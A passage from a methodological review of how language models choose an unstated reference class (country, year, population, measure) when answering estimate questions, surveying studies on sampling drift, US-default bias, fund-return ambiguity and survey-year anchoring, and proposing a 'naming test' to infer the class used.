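Another rival to class choice is a pull towards what is desirable. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, asked models three separate questions about each of 500 topics in ten domains, including public health and economic trends. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day (A), the ideal number (I), and simply "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day" (S, which they call the sample). They measured drift as

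α = (A − S) × sign(A − I).

The last term is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between A and I makes it comparable across topics. If a model gives an average of four hours, an ideal of two and a sample of three, α is one hour, or half the distance from the average to the ideal.

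OpenAI's GPT-4 gave usable answers for 444 topics in which the average and the ideal differed. Its sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of them, or 68%, when chance would give about half. Across models, the share ranged from 54% for the smallest Llama 2 model, which was not clearly different from chance, to 78% for Llama 3 70B with instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a text predictor to follow requests. The effect was generally stronger in larger and instruction-tuned models.

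These counts record only which side of the average a sample falls on, so they are weaker evidence than they look. In a list of 36 everyday quantities that the team ran with randomness switched off, at least 17 of the samples are 2 or 3. For text messages sent in a day, the average is 94, the ideal is 50 and the sample is 3. That counts as drift towards the ideal, although 3 is far beyond it. The ideal is lower than the average for most items on the list, so a model that output 3 for every item would often appear to drift towards the ideal.

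An experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues showed GPT-4 a hundred people's glubbing hours, centred on 45, each with a grade from A+ to D−. They kept the request the same and changed only which hours earned good grades:

| Hours with the best grades | Average the model reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
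| Close to 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The grades clearly moved the samples, but GPT-4 reported the average correctly in all three conditions. This suggests that drift is less of a concern when the model is asked directly for an average. Wording can matter a lot with real topics. On the list of 36 real topics, the model estimated that the average share of adults in a city who smoke is 20.5%, but its sample was 3%.

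In a medical test, the model played a doctor and chose recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its choice was on the same side of its own average as the ideal, which was usually shorter than the average. A reader who saw only the short times might suppose that the model was using a class of younger or healthier patients.

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, keeps the team's conclusion. The drift in models was almost uncorrelated with the drift in people on the same questions (−0.02), so asking people what they would prefer doesn't predict a model's ideals. The team's project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists the source of these ideals as an open question and notes that prompts meant to remove the bias removed only some of it.

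For diabetes the ideal rate is presumably zero, so drift toward it could lower an answer from 14% to 11%. That would match the International Diabetes Federation's world figure, and the model would appear to have used the world as its reference class. The match definition can't distinguish this drift from actual use of the class. The naming definition works better because drift that lowers the answer equally whether or not the class is named doesn't affect the comparison.

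### Descriptions, samples and token probabilities

One can ask a model for a distribution, read its token probabilities, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers. These three methods can give different results.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared the distributions a model describes with the answers it gives over repeated calls. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, although it described the distribution correctly when asked. Requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100 produced 42 in 78% of calls, and when the request ruled out 42, the most common answer became 37.

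They found a similar gap with real opinions when they asked GPT-4o to answer 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys as 100 different people, then compared the combined answers with Pew's results. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. The error was 0.46 for the combined answers and 0.22 when the model described the public's answers in one reply. Even on the 25 questions where its descriptions were worst, their error was 0.34, against 0.49 for the combined answers.

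Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three small, open, instruction-tuned models with their untuned versions on five simple distributions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Rewording the Pew questions and shuffling the options from call to call reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36, so varying the prompt recovers some of the variation in answers that is lost when the same prompt is repeated.

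Their study excludes factual recall, where repeating one answer is usually desirable. Repetition is less clearly desirable when a question is underspecified, because it has several correct answers. Suppose a model would put the chance that "adults" means Americans at 60%, and the chance that it means everyone in the world at 40%. It might report these odds accurately when asked, yet answer "16%" every time someone asks the diabetes question. Twenty identical answers would suggest that it had considered only Americans. If someone asked for a single best estimate that allowed for both readings, it might answer 14%. The class that the model appears to use would then depend on how the question was asked.

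The drift results are open to the same doubt. A "sample" from GPT-4 may be the one answer its training favours in that context, rather than a draw from any distribution. In the glubbing control, the statistical test found no difference between the samples and the hours shown, but that test mainly detects a shift up or down, so a model that answered 45 every time could also have passed it.

Inspecting token probabilities doesn't solve the problem. On some of the simple distributions, GPT-4o assigned its first choice more than a million times the probability of its second, even though the instructions called for a mixture. A single sharp peak at 16 on the diabetes question therefore wouldn't prove that the model had no other interpretation available.

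A model also assigns probabilities to wordings rather than to estimates. "11%", "about 11 percent" and "one in nine" express nearly the same answer, but a model may divide its probability among them differently from one prompt to the next. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes adding up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing, then checking the totals against cases where the right probability is known. Some services return probabilities for only a few tokens. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, points out that the rest are missing, not zero. A class may therefore have support that the user can't see.

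### When there may be no class at all

A model's answer may have no reference class behind it. The model with the leaflet repeated a figure it had learned without any population attached. Whoever first calculated that figure had a class in mind, and one might trace it. That would explain where the model's sentence came from, but it wouldn't show that the model took the question to be about those people.

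An answer may also blend classes. A reply of 13%, for example, could be a compromise between the world figure and the American total. A blend can also be the actual rate for a broader class. In the hospital example, 18% of staff worked in surgical wards, where 13% had anxiety, and 82% worked elsewhere, where 10% did. The rate for all staff is 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10%, or about 11%. This was the right estimate of Sam's chance of having anxiety, because nothing indicated Sam's ward. A blend weighted by the number of people in each group gives the rate for the combined population, but one weighted by doubt about what the question means need not describe any group of people. One often can't tell from the answer alone which kind of weights produced it.

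### The naming definition

From here on, "the model used class C" is meant in the naming sense. The *unnamed answer* is the model's estimate when the question doesn't state the class, and a *named answer* is its estimate when the question does. The model used C if the unnamed answer matches the named answer for C, within the variation between repeated calls, and differs from the named answers for the other admissible classes. For example, if the unnamed answer is 16% and the named answers are 16% for the United States and 11% for the world, the model used the United States class.

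The main advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require the model's figure for C to be correct. Suppose a model wrongly gives 20% as the share of Americans with diabetes, and also gives 20% when no country is named. It has used the American class with the wrong value. Under the match definition, it wouldn't count as using that class, because 20% isn't the actual American figure. Anyone who wants to know whether a poor score reflects class mismatch has to separate the choice of class from factual mistakes. The definition also works for commercial models whose internal states outsiders can't inspect.

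The difference between two answers may also persist when the answers themselves change. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), which reports experiments with simulated societies of language models, recorded a baseline rate of giving that rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days under the same model name. Certain reports about a partner reduced giving throughout. But a strong response to evidence stated in percentages appeared in one version of the model and not in another. The answers with and without a named reference class should therefore come from the same model at about the same time.

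The definition doesn't identify the mechanism. When the model gives two populations the same figure, the definition also can't distinguish between interpreting the question as being about one of them and borrowing evidence from it. If the answers for several named classes match the answer given when no class is named, the definition narrows the choice to those classes but can't pick one. If the model compromises at 13%, which matches neither the American nor the world answer, then under the definition it used neither class, even if both contributed.

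Naming a class can also have effects beyond specifying the population. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for short stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped. If something similar happens with numbers, naming a class could change a model's estimate even if the model was already using that class.

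## What models assume when a question leaves something open

Applying the naming definition requires a model's answers both with and without the class in the question. Few researchers have collected both for estimated quantities such as diabetes rates. There is much more evidence from questions about facts, laws and medical guidelines that leave out the country, and from financial questions that leave out details of the investment or the investor. Most of these studies compare a model's answer with the correct answers for several countries or readings, which is closer to the match definition.

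Some missing details are easier to fill in than others. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) includes a scheme for labelling questions about data. If a question gives no date, the annotator decides whether the person probably wants the latest figures or whether no assumption is safe. If it gives no place, the annotator decides whether it covers every place or is ambiguous. "What share of adults have diabetes?" is in the present tense, so it is fairly safe to assume the person wants the latest figures, but no assumption about the country is as safe.

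### Which country's facts

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test built from 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" Translators put the questions into 12 languages without adding clues to the country. In Hebrew, for instance, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would point to Israel. Annotators then found the answers for 49 *locales*, each a language paired with a country, for a total of 2,156 answers. The researchers asked 32 models every question once in each language, with no other instructions.

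They measured US bias separately for each of the 11 languages other than English, then averaged the results:

B is the share of questions where the response includes the US answer, minus the share of question–locale pairs where the correct answer is the same as the US answer.

The second term corrects for cases where a local answer is the same as the American one. If someone asks in Indonesian about the drinking age and a model answers 21, it may be giving the American answer, but 21 is also correct for Indonesia. Suppose a language is spoken in four countries, one of which has the same answer as the United States. A model that chose among the four at random would give the US answer 25% of the time, so the formula subtracts 25% for that question.

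On average, the responses included the US answer 50% of the time, compared with the 26% that collisions would produce, which is a bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The two terms aren't quite comparable, because the first counts any response that mentions the US answer, while the second describes a model that picks one country. The United States is one of LocQA's 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so a model that answered every Spanish question by listing the answers for all 20 would always include the US answer. It would score as heavily biased even though it had assumed nothing about where the user lived.

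Long answers account for much of the bias. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In 8.7%, several answers were valid and the model chose one that matched the American answer. For example, it replied "911" to a Spanish question about the emergency number, and 911 is also correct for Mexico. In 6.5%, the model replaced the local answer with the American one, and only these responses clearly show a model using the wrong country.

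Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared countries that share a language. For each country, they divided its share of the matches in a model's responses by its share of the matches in the answer key, so a ratio of 1 means the country appears as often as expected. In French, France had a ratio above 1, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were below 1. In English, the United States was above 1, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were below. Countries with more speakers tended to have higher ratios, but the effect was modest. The ratio rose by 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers, and the logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation. It is reasonable for a model to favour large countries to some extent, since a question in French is more likely to come from France than from Haiti.

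Instruction tuning increased the US bias in every family of open models that the team compared, but it generally reduced the distortion between countries that share a language. Both changes probably happened because tuned models give more answers per question. The increase in answers correlated closely with the increase in US bias (0.95). Tuned models seem to have learned to mention America as an extra case, which isn't the same as assuming that the user is American. A single-number estimate has no room for an extra case, so it is hard to say how tuning would affect it.

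The team then named the place, with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. They didn't necessarily give it more often, because they made fewer errors overall. For example, three American answers among five errors is a larger share than eight among 20. The team checked the models' answers against the answer key but didn't report whether they matched the same model's answers when no place was named, so the results can't serve as a naming test.

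An AI judge scored the responses and found no usable answer in 18% of them. Its scores matched people's on 92% of a sample of 80.

### Which country's laws

In a second audit, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", without naming a country. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, under three system prompts (instructions that the model receives before the user's message) to test the effect of the instructions. A bilingual human annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules it described, or as a comparison of several countries or a general answer.

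The paper's abstract gives two headline figures: 74.5% of responses to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. Both come only from the condition in which the system prompt demanded a single answer. Pooling the results for all seven models gives these shares for each condition:

| System prompt | English: US rules | English: several countries or general | Chinese: Chinese rules | Chinese: several countries or general |
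|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% | 51% | 48% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25% | 73% | 45% | 53% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 9% | 53.3% | 43% |

When the system prompt didn't demand a single answer, most responses to English prompts didn't settle on a country. Adding that demand tripled the share that used American rules, but it made little difference in Chinese, where about half of the responses described Chinese rules under every system prompt.

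The prompt's language mattered more than the model's country of origin. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, used Chinese rules in 38% of its responses to Chinese prompts and in none of its responses to English ones. All seven models were more likely to use American rules when prompted in English and Chinese rules when prompted in Chinese.

A request for an estimate resembles the single-answer condition, because a person who wants one figure leaves no room for a comparison. But it would be a mistake to expect three quarters of English estimates to describe Americans, because a model can avoid choosing a country. On a question about taxes, it can say that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates. For diabetes, it could give the world figure, but nobody knows how often models would do that.

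The prompts are also bare phrases, and real users usually give more context. Wang and Suresh didn't test versions that named a country, and the companies that run the models may add hidden instructions. The labels are fairly reliable, since a second coder agreed with 83% of a sample of 150. Coders could label the responses because one about American tax mentions the Internal Revenue Service or a federal law, but a reply of "16%" contains no such clue.

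### Medical advice with and without a location

Changing the language doesn't always change the country. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 fictional cases in which an American guideline on brain and spine imaging conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European body. They asked models from the United States, France and China which scan to order, first without naming a guideline and then naming one. The table gives the number of cases, out of 30, in which each model followed the guideline:

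| Prompt | Guideline followed | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none named | American | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| French, none named | American | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| American guideline named | American | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Other guideline named | The one named | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Other guideline named and attached | The one named | 27 | 24 | 26 |

The first two rows seem to show that the models strongly assume the doctor is American, and the French model does so even in French. The last two rows suggest another explanation. The models usually failed to follow a non-American guideline when the researchers only named it, but followed it in at least 24 of 30 cases when given the full text. Apparently they hadn't learned these guidelines well. A model that has learned only the American rule may give it to every doctor, whatever country it assumes the doctor is in, just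 as the imaginary model with no figure for Zimbabwe gave its default of 12%. Models could also fall back on a default when estimating figures for countries with few published surveys.

Wong came closer to a naming test. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and nausea to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and recorded how often the model recommended the emergency room. Each version ran 30 times:

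| Language of the prompt | No location | "Located in the United States" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Placing the patient in Tokyo reduced the English rate to 7%, and in Mumbai to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and applies that country's medical customs.

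The English results fit this fairly well. The answer without a location was closer to the American answer than to the ones for Tokyo and Mumbai, so the model used the United States by the naming definition. But the sample is too small to rule out a real difference between 30% and 40%, and Wong didn't try Britain or Australia, which might have matched just as well. When Veselovsky and colleagues added "I live in the United States" to English questions, the answers did change. Whether a model assumes the United States just because a question is in English seems to depend on the model and the question.

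The other languages are harder to explain. Even when the prompt named the United States, the rates for the six languages ranged from 40% to 97%. They should have been about the same if language mattered only as a clue to the patient's location. The added sentence evidently did more than specify that location, perhaps because a Chinese speaker who mentions being in America seems to be asking about something unusual. The naming definition carries this risk because a country's name can affect an answer in other ways. The results also come from one model and one set of symptoms.

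### Which measure, and whose circumstances

The diabetes question leaves open what to count as well as where. The best evidence on this kind of gap concerns Indian mutual funds. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, start from the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Investors can buy the fund directly or through a distributor, whose commission raises the fees. They can put in one sum or pay monthly, and they can leave the gains in the fund or take payouts. These are five correct answers as of September 30, 2026:

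| Plan | Money in and out | Period | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (through a distributor) | Gains left in the fund | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct | Gains left in the fund | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular | Gains paid out | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct | 5,000 rupees a month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct | One sum | 5 years | 15.67% |

The first two rows describe the same portfolio over the same period, but their returns on a million rupees differ by about 29,300 rupees. When rounded to whole percentages, the five readings give only three distinct values, so an answer of "15%" could refer to either the direct plan over three years or the regular plan with payouts.

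Yadav and colleagues use the term *frame collapse* for an answer that commits to one such reading without establishing or stating it. They ran three studies of how this happens, and also tested AI judges and a prompt meant to prevent it. The studies weren't designed to measure how often it happens with real users.

In Study 1, three models answered precisely and vaguely worded questions. A lookup tool sometimes gave them a single record with an unclear label and sometimes every relevant figure, clearly labelled. For 14 of the questions, the single record held something other than what the user wanted. On those questions, the models answered wrongly in 96 of 126 cases with the single record and in 7 of 126 with the labelled figures.

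In one case, the user wanted the net inflow into equity funds (money invested minus money withdrawn). The record contained only "growth: 84955", which was the month's change in the funds' total assets in crores (tens of millions) of rupees. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reported this number as the net inflow, which was actually 29,329 crores.

This comparison changed two things at once, because the labelled data also included the right figure. To test the label alone, the team kept the single record, labelled it accurately, and tested three small models. The label reduced false descriptions of the figure from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record described a different company or fund. It reduced them only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when the record held a measure closely related to the requested one, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow. Diagnosed and total diabetes are also closely related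 measures. If the result holds for larger models and other subjects, a model that finds a clearly labelled table of diagnosed cases might still report its figure as the total.

The model took the figure from the record, so nothing here shows what it assumes by default. Because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, their estimates may use the reference class of the first page they find.

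Study 2 gave eleven current models the price records of ten funds. Some questions stated both the plan and the way the investor paid in, and others left one of these open. Two AI models read each answer, and the results include only the answers on which they agreed. Of the 713 answers that gave a figure for an open question, 149 didn't mention the choice that the question left open. Five of the eleven models produced 140 of these.

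Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the open choice in every answer that counted. The two readers disagreed about some of the models' answers to questions that required fetching data. If none of those answers mentioned the choice, the share of answers omitting it would be 10% for Claude and 30% for GPT. Both models also answered every fully specified question correctly.

Most models listed both plans when the question didn't say which one the investor held. They listed the plan in the first column of the data first in 130 of 145 such answers, and swapping the columns changed which plan they listed first in 61 of 84 pairs. Grok 4.7 called the regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers where that plan was in the first column, and in none where it was in the second.

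The layout didn't explain everything. When an investor wrote "I have been investing" since 2021, which suggests repeated payments, all 81 answers that didn't specify how the money was paid in were based on one initial sum.

**A missing fact about the investor.** Study 3 used *agents*, which are models that can call tools. These agents could look up an investor's profile, holdings and fund prices. In one case, an Indian citizen living abroad wants to know how much a sale will bring in. The bank should receive 536,350 rupees after tax, but an agent that leaves out the tax withheld from non-residents would calculate 552,835.

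With the residency status removed from the profile, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that anything was missing. In another 15 runs, it looked up the non-resident status every time, but in 14 of them it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that ignored residency. GPT-4.1 could state the 30% withholding rate when asked, but left the tax out in all ten runs of that case.

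The team chose these two models because they had failed in earlier trials, and Study 3 has only two cases. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better, looking up the necessary fact without prompting and answering correctly in all 20 of their runs. In Study 1, however, GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and pointed out the problem or asked a question in the other 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99, about as many as the older models. A model that looks up missing facts can therefore still accept a badly labelled one.

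### Estimates about populations

These audits give good reason to expect that models will often fill a gap without saying so, but they don't show how often this happens with estimates. Only one of LocQA's 44 questions is about a statistical average, the number of children per family. It was grouped with questions about the retirement age and success in the football World Cup. US bias was 0.07 for these three questions and 0.30 for those about government and infrastructure, but with so few questions, the difference is weak evidence about estimates. Study 2 compared open and fully specified questions with numerical answers, but the models could read the numbers from a table instead of estimating them.

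Estimates are also harder to match to a country than a drinking age is, because so many countries have similar rates.

Researchers sometimes leave out the country when they ask models for medical estimates. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), which describes a system for taking patients' medical histories, prints a prompt that asks how many of "1,000,000 typical adults" with a given risk factor currently have a given disease. The instructions rule out lifetime risk and explain how to treat broad disease labels but don't mention a country. Survey researchers can be more careful. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, specifies both the country and the year.

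Asking about a "typical" person still leaves the population open, because a model's typical person may be unlike the average one. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared patient cases written by Chinese models with national data. Men made up 79.2% of one model's cases of hypertension, compared with 42.4% in the data. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to guess who had written 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before a cruise. Most of the models that guessed favoured someone white, urban, educated and well off, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Both studies are about an imagined individual, and the second told the models to guess, so neither shows which population a model would use for a rate. But they suggest that a question about "a person" could produce a different estimate from one about "adults".

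A benchmark can have a hidden reference class too. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested models on 169 tasks drawn from ten American datasets. Its sample questions include "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and one from a 45-year-old woman who wants to know her probability of having diabetes. Neither question names a country, but the answers are scored against American data. A score of 0 means a model did no better than a crude baseline such as guessing evenly among the answers, and 100 means its answers were indistinguishable from the survey data. When asked for probabilities directly, the best open models averaged 41 on the simpler tasks and 33 on those that combined several personal characteristics.

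Plečko and colleagues conclude that models know little about real populations. That may well be true, since *OpenEstimate* found large errors even when questions stated the population. But a model that answered accurately for the whole world would also lose points here, and we can't tell from the scores how many points models lost this way. Repeating the questions with "in the United States" added would give a direct estimate of that number. If the scores rose sharply, a mismatch in reference class would partly explain the original results.

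Even within one country, two reasonable choices of official statistics can give measured errors that differ threefold for the same data. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million fictional Koreans released by NVIDIA. The documentation mentions official population data but not the date or the definition of the population. Song and Hong calculated the largest possible error in the share of any group defined by sex, age and province. It was 1.81 percentage points against the population register for April 2026, but 0.56 points against the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. Unlike the census count, the register includes citizens who live abroad. NVIDIA's software built these demographics from official statistics, so the example is not evidence about a model's own assumptions.

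Sometimes no reference class fits a model's answers. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in a depression questionnaire as people of various races, genders, incomes and relationship statuses. The instructions asked for statistically likely answers and cited American federal sources, which largely established that the simulated people were American. On a scale from 0 to 24, the simulated scores were still 2.8 to 5.5 points above the American averages for every group that Keough could check. Newer survey data narrowed the gap by about a point. The only comparison group that scored higher than the models was people starting treatment for severe symptoms.

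The scores were too high both when the prompt resembled a clinic's intake form and when it was a person's description of themselves. The form may have led the models to treat the people as patients, but that would not explain the high scores for the self-descriptions. Someone who looked only for the population that best matched the scores would settle on one between the general public and people entering treatment, and might credit the models with answering a question about a group that nobody had mentioned.

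## Inferring the class from a model's answers

A match between a model's answers and a class is more informative if we list the possible classes in advance. We also need to repeat the question with each class named, because the model may have the wrong figure for the class it used.

### The procedure

1. List the candidate classes before looking at any answers.
2. Find the correct value for each class. These are the candidate truths.
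3. Keep the questions on which the candidate truths differ by more than the model's usual error.
4. Ask each question without naming a class, in several wordings and many separate calls, and average the answers.
5. Find the candidate truth nearest to that average.
6. Ask again, naming one class at a time, with the same model at about the same time.
7. Find the named answer nearest to the unnamed answer, and check that the other named answers are further away than variation between calls would explain.

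Steps 1 to 5 are *nearest-match inference*, which relies on the definition of a match. Steps 6 and 7 are the *naming test*, which compares the model's answers only with one another.

In this example for the diabetes question, the official values are real and the model's answers are invented:

| Class named in the question | Official value | Model's average answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% |
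| World, all cases | 11.1% or 14% | 12% |
| United States, all cases | 15.8% | 15% |
| United States, diagnosed cases | 11.3% | 9% |

Nearest-match inference picks diagnosed Americans, because 11.3% is the official value closest to 12%. But the International Diabetes Federation's world figure is only 0.2 points further away, so this is weak evidence. The naming test points clearly to the world, since the model gives 12% for the world and quite different figures for both American classes. Matching against official values gave the wrong class because the model's own figure for diagnosed Americans is too low.

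Step 3 would have shown that the question separates these classes poorly. A better question is "What share of adults with diabetes don't know they have it?" The Federation's world figure is 43%, while the American figures imply about 28% (4.5 points out of 15.8). An answer of 40% would be much closer to the world figure. We could also keep the questions with collisions and correct for them, as LocQA does, but dropping them is simpler if enough others remain.

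Step 7 requires an estimate of how much the answers vary. If single answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of 20 answers has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/20), or about 0.5 points. The three-point gap between the unnamed answer and the answer for all American cases is too large to be chance, but a half-point gap could easily be chance. The wording should also vary between calls, because repeating one prompt tends to understate the variation.

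### Which year an undated answer describes

Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp carried out most of these steps in their September 2026 study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. Their candidate classes were the adults of one country in different years. They took the correct values from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and trust in many countries and is repeated in rounds called *waves*. They used 40 countries with three or four waves each between about 1999 and 2023.

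The team condensed ten survey items into two scores per country. One score runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Together they place each country on a map. Most scores lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre.

Four models estimated how people would answer each item, giving a probability for every option. The team averaged ten replies to each prompt and placed the result on the same map. There were three versions of the prompt:

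- no country or year ("a population of adults")
- a country only ("adults living in Argentina")
- a country and a survey year ("adults living in Argentina in 2017")

For each country, the team defined the model's *implicit anchor* as the wave nearest on the map to the answer that named the country but no year. The lag is the number of years between that wave and the country's latest one. Four countries had hardly changed, which left 36 for this part of the study. In the table, the last two columns cover all 40 countries:

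| Model | Average lag | Median lag | Countries nearest their latest wave | Distance from latest wave, no year named | Reduction when the prompt named the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0 | 56% | 0.153 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0 | 58% | 0.238 | 0.006 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 5.5 years | 42% | 0.193 | 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 36% | 0.177 | −0.005 |

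Waves are usually several years apart, so all these average lags are shorter than the usual gap between waves. They also depend on some very small differences in how closely a model's answers match each wave. For example, Claude's answers were on average 0.180 units from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before.

The confidence intervals for all four average lags exclude zero, but this is weaker evidence of a preference for the past than it seems. Lag is measured back from the latest wave, so it can't be negative, and random error can only increase the average. Suppose a country moved in a straight line between surveys in 2006, 2012 and 2018, and a model's errors are random and much larger than the movement. The 2006 and 2018 surveys will each be nearest to the model's estimate about half the time, so the average lag will be about six years even though the model has no preference for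 the past. The real errors were smaller relative to the movement, but large enough to account for some of the lag.

The direction of the errors doesn't fit reliance on older data very well either. Nearly all the countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so an out-of-date answer should be too low on both scores. Three of the four models did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end, but three also placed them too far towards self-expression.

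### Why naming the latest year matters

Adding the latest year to the question barely moved the models' answers towards the latest survey, as the last column of the table shows. GPT-5.5 had the largest average improvement, 0.009 units, and its answers were off by 0.193 units before the year was added. If the models had been answering undated questions for an older year, their answers should have moved more.

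Claude's answers were about as inaccurate when the prompt specified the latest year as when it didn't. This suggests that Claude had a mistaken picture of the present, rather than that it chose an older reference class. The nearest-match results alone couldn't distinguish these explanations, because Claude's answers could have been good estimates for seven years ago.

The test might have missed a real choice of an older year if models respond only weakly to any year. In the study, years did have an effect, at least when they were far apart. When the prompts named a country's first and last survey years, the models moved most countries in roughly the right direction. For the ten countries that had changed steadily, the typical movement was between 45% and 68% of the real one, depending on the model.

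We can roughly estimate how much naming the latest year should have helped. Suppose a country moved 0.12 units in the six years before its latest survey, and the undated answer describes the start of that period but is also off by 0.15 units at right angles to the movement. The answer is then 0.19 units from the latest survey. If naming the year moved the answer by 60% of the country's real movement, the distance would fall to 0.16, an improvement of about 0.03, which is well above anything in the table. For a country that had moved only half as far, the improvement would be about 0.01, which the study could hardly have distinguished from zero. The test is therefore fairly persuasive for countries that changed quickly, but much less so for the others.

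Some models may also represent a year only as "more modern" or "less modern". To check this, the team shuffled each model's movements between survey periods and compared them with the real movements again. Across the 36 countries, Gemini's movements fitted clearly better in the right order than shuffled, Claude's fitted narrowly better, and GPT's and Qwen's did not fit significantly better. If a model has learned only the general trend, a date can't correct its errors about a particular country. The team notes that a model may also contain information about a period that a simple date doesn't bring out.

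Naming the country had a much larger effect. It moved the answers by 0.39 to 0.55 units on average and reduced their distance from the latest survey from 0.49–0.62 units to 0.15–0.24. The procedure can therefore detect a change of class when the models respond to it.

The same data show that a naming test can have too many candidates. With no country in the prompt, Gemini's answer was closest to its own answer for Uruguay. GPT's and Claude's were closest to Argentina, and Qwen's was closest to Taiwan. The United States came second for Gemini and third for GPT and Qwen, but wasn't among Claude's nearest five. Gemini's match with Uruguay is poor evidence that Uruguayans were its reference class, because with 40 countries on a two-dimensional map, one of them will be close to almost any point in the middle.

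The unnamed answers don't seem to describe the average of all the countries either. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40 units, and the unnamed answers had a larger average error. They may not describe any particular population.

### More countries and older years

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with six models and 72 countries. It used individual questions from the World Values Survey and another international survey, with data from 1985 to 2022. A typical prompt, with or without a year, asked what percentage of people in France would choose each answer to a question about the environment.

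The newest survey year was the closest match for 46% to 48% of undated predictions, depending on the model, after excluding the quarter of each model's predictions that were furthest from every survey. This does not by itself show a strong preference for the past, because choosing at random would pick the newest year 50% of the time for any question with only two survey years.

Naming a year improved between 20% and 44% of the predictions and made a similar share worse. However, on the questions where opinion had changed the most, naming the older year brought the predictions closer to that year's survey on average in all six models, while naming the newer year helped little. We would expect this if the undated predictions were already estimates for the present, because only the older date would then change the question.

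Between 11% and 54% of the dated predictions were identical to the undated one, and this happened more often for the newer year. The models may have used the newer year or ignored the date. Saha and colleagues found that where opinion had changed noticeably, both dated predictions were closer to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of the pairs, so the models often made too little use of the date. These results support the lesson from the World Values Survey study, although the two studies aren't independent because they share some data.

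### A case where models do use an older class

Naming a date in the question can greatly change a model's answer. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province a place was in, usually giving its old address. It asked each question three ways: with no date, with "as of" followed by a month that came after the reform, and with a mention of the reform itself.

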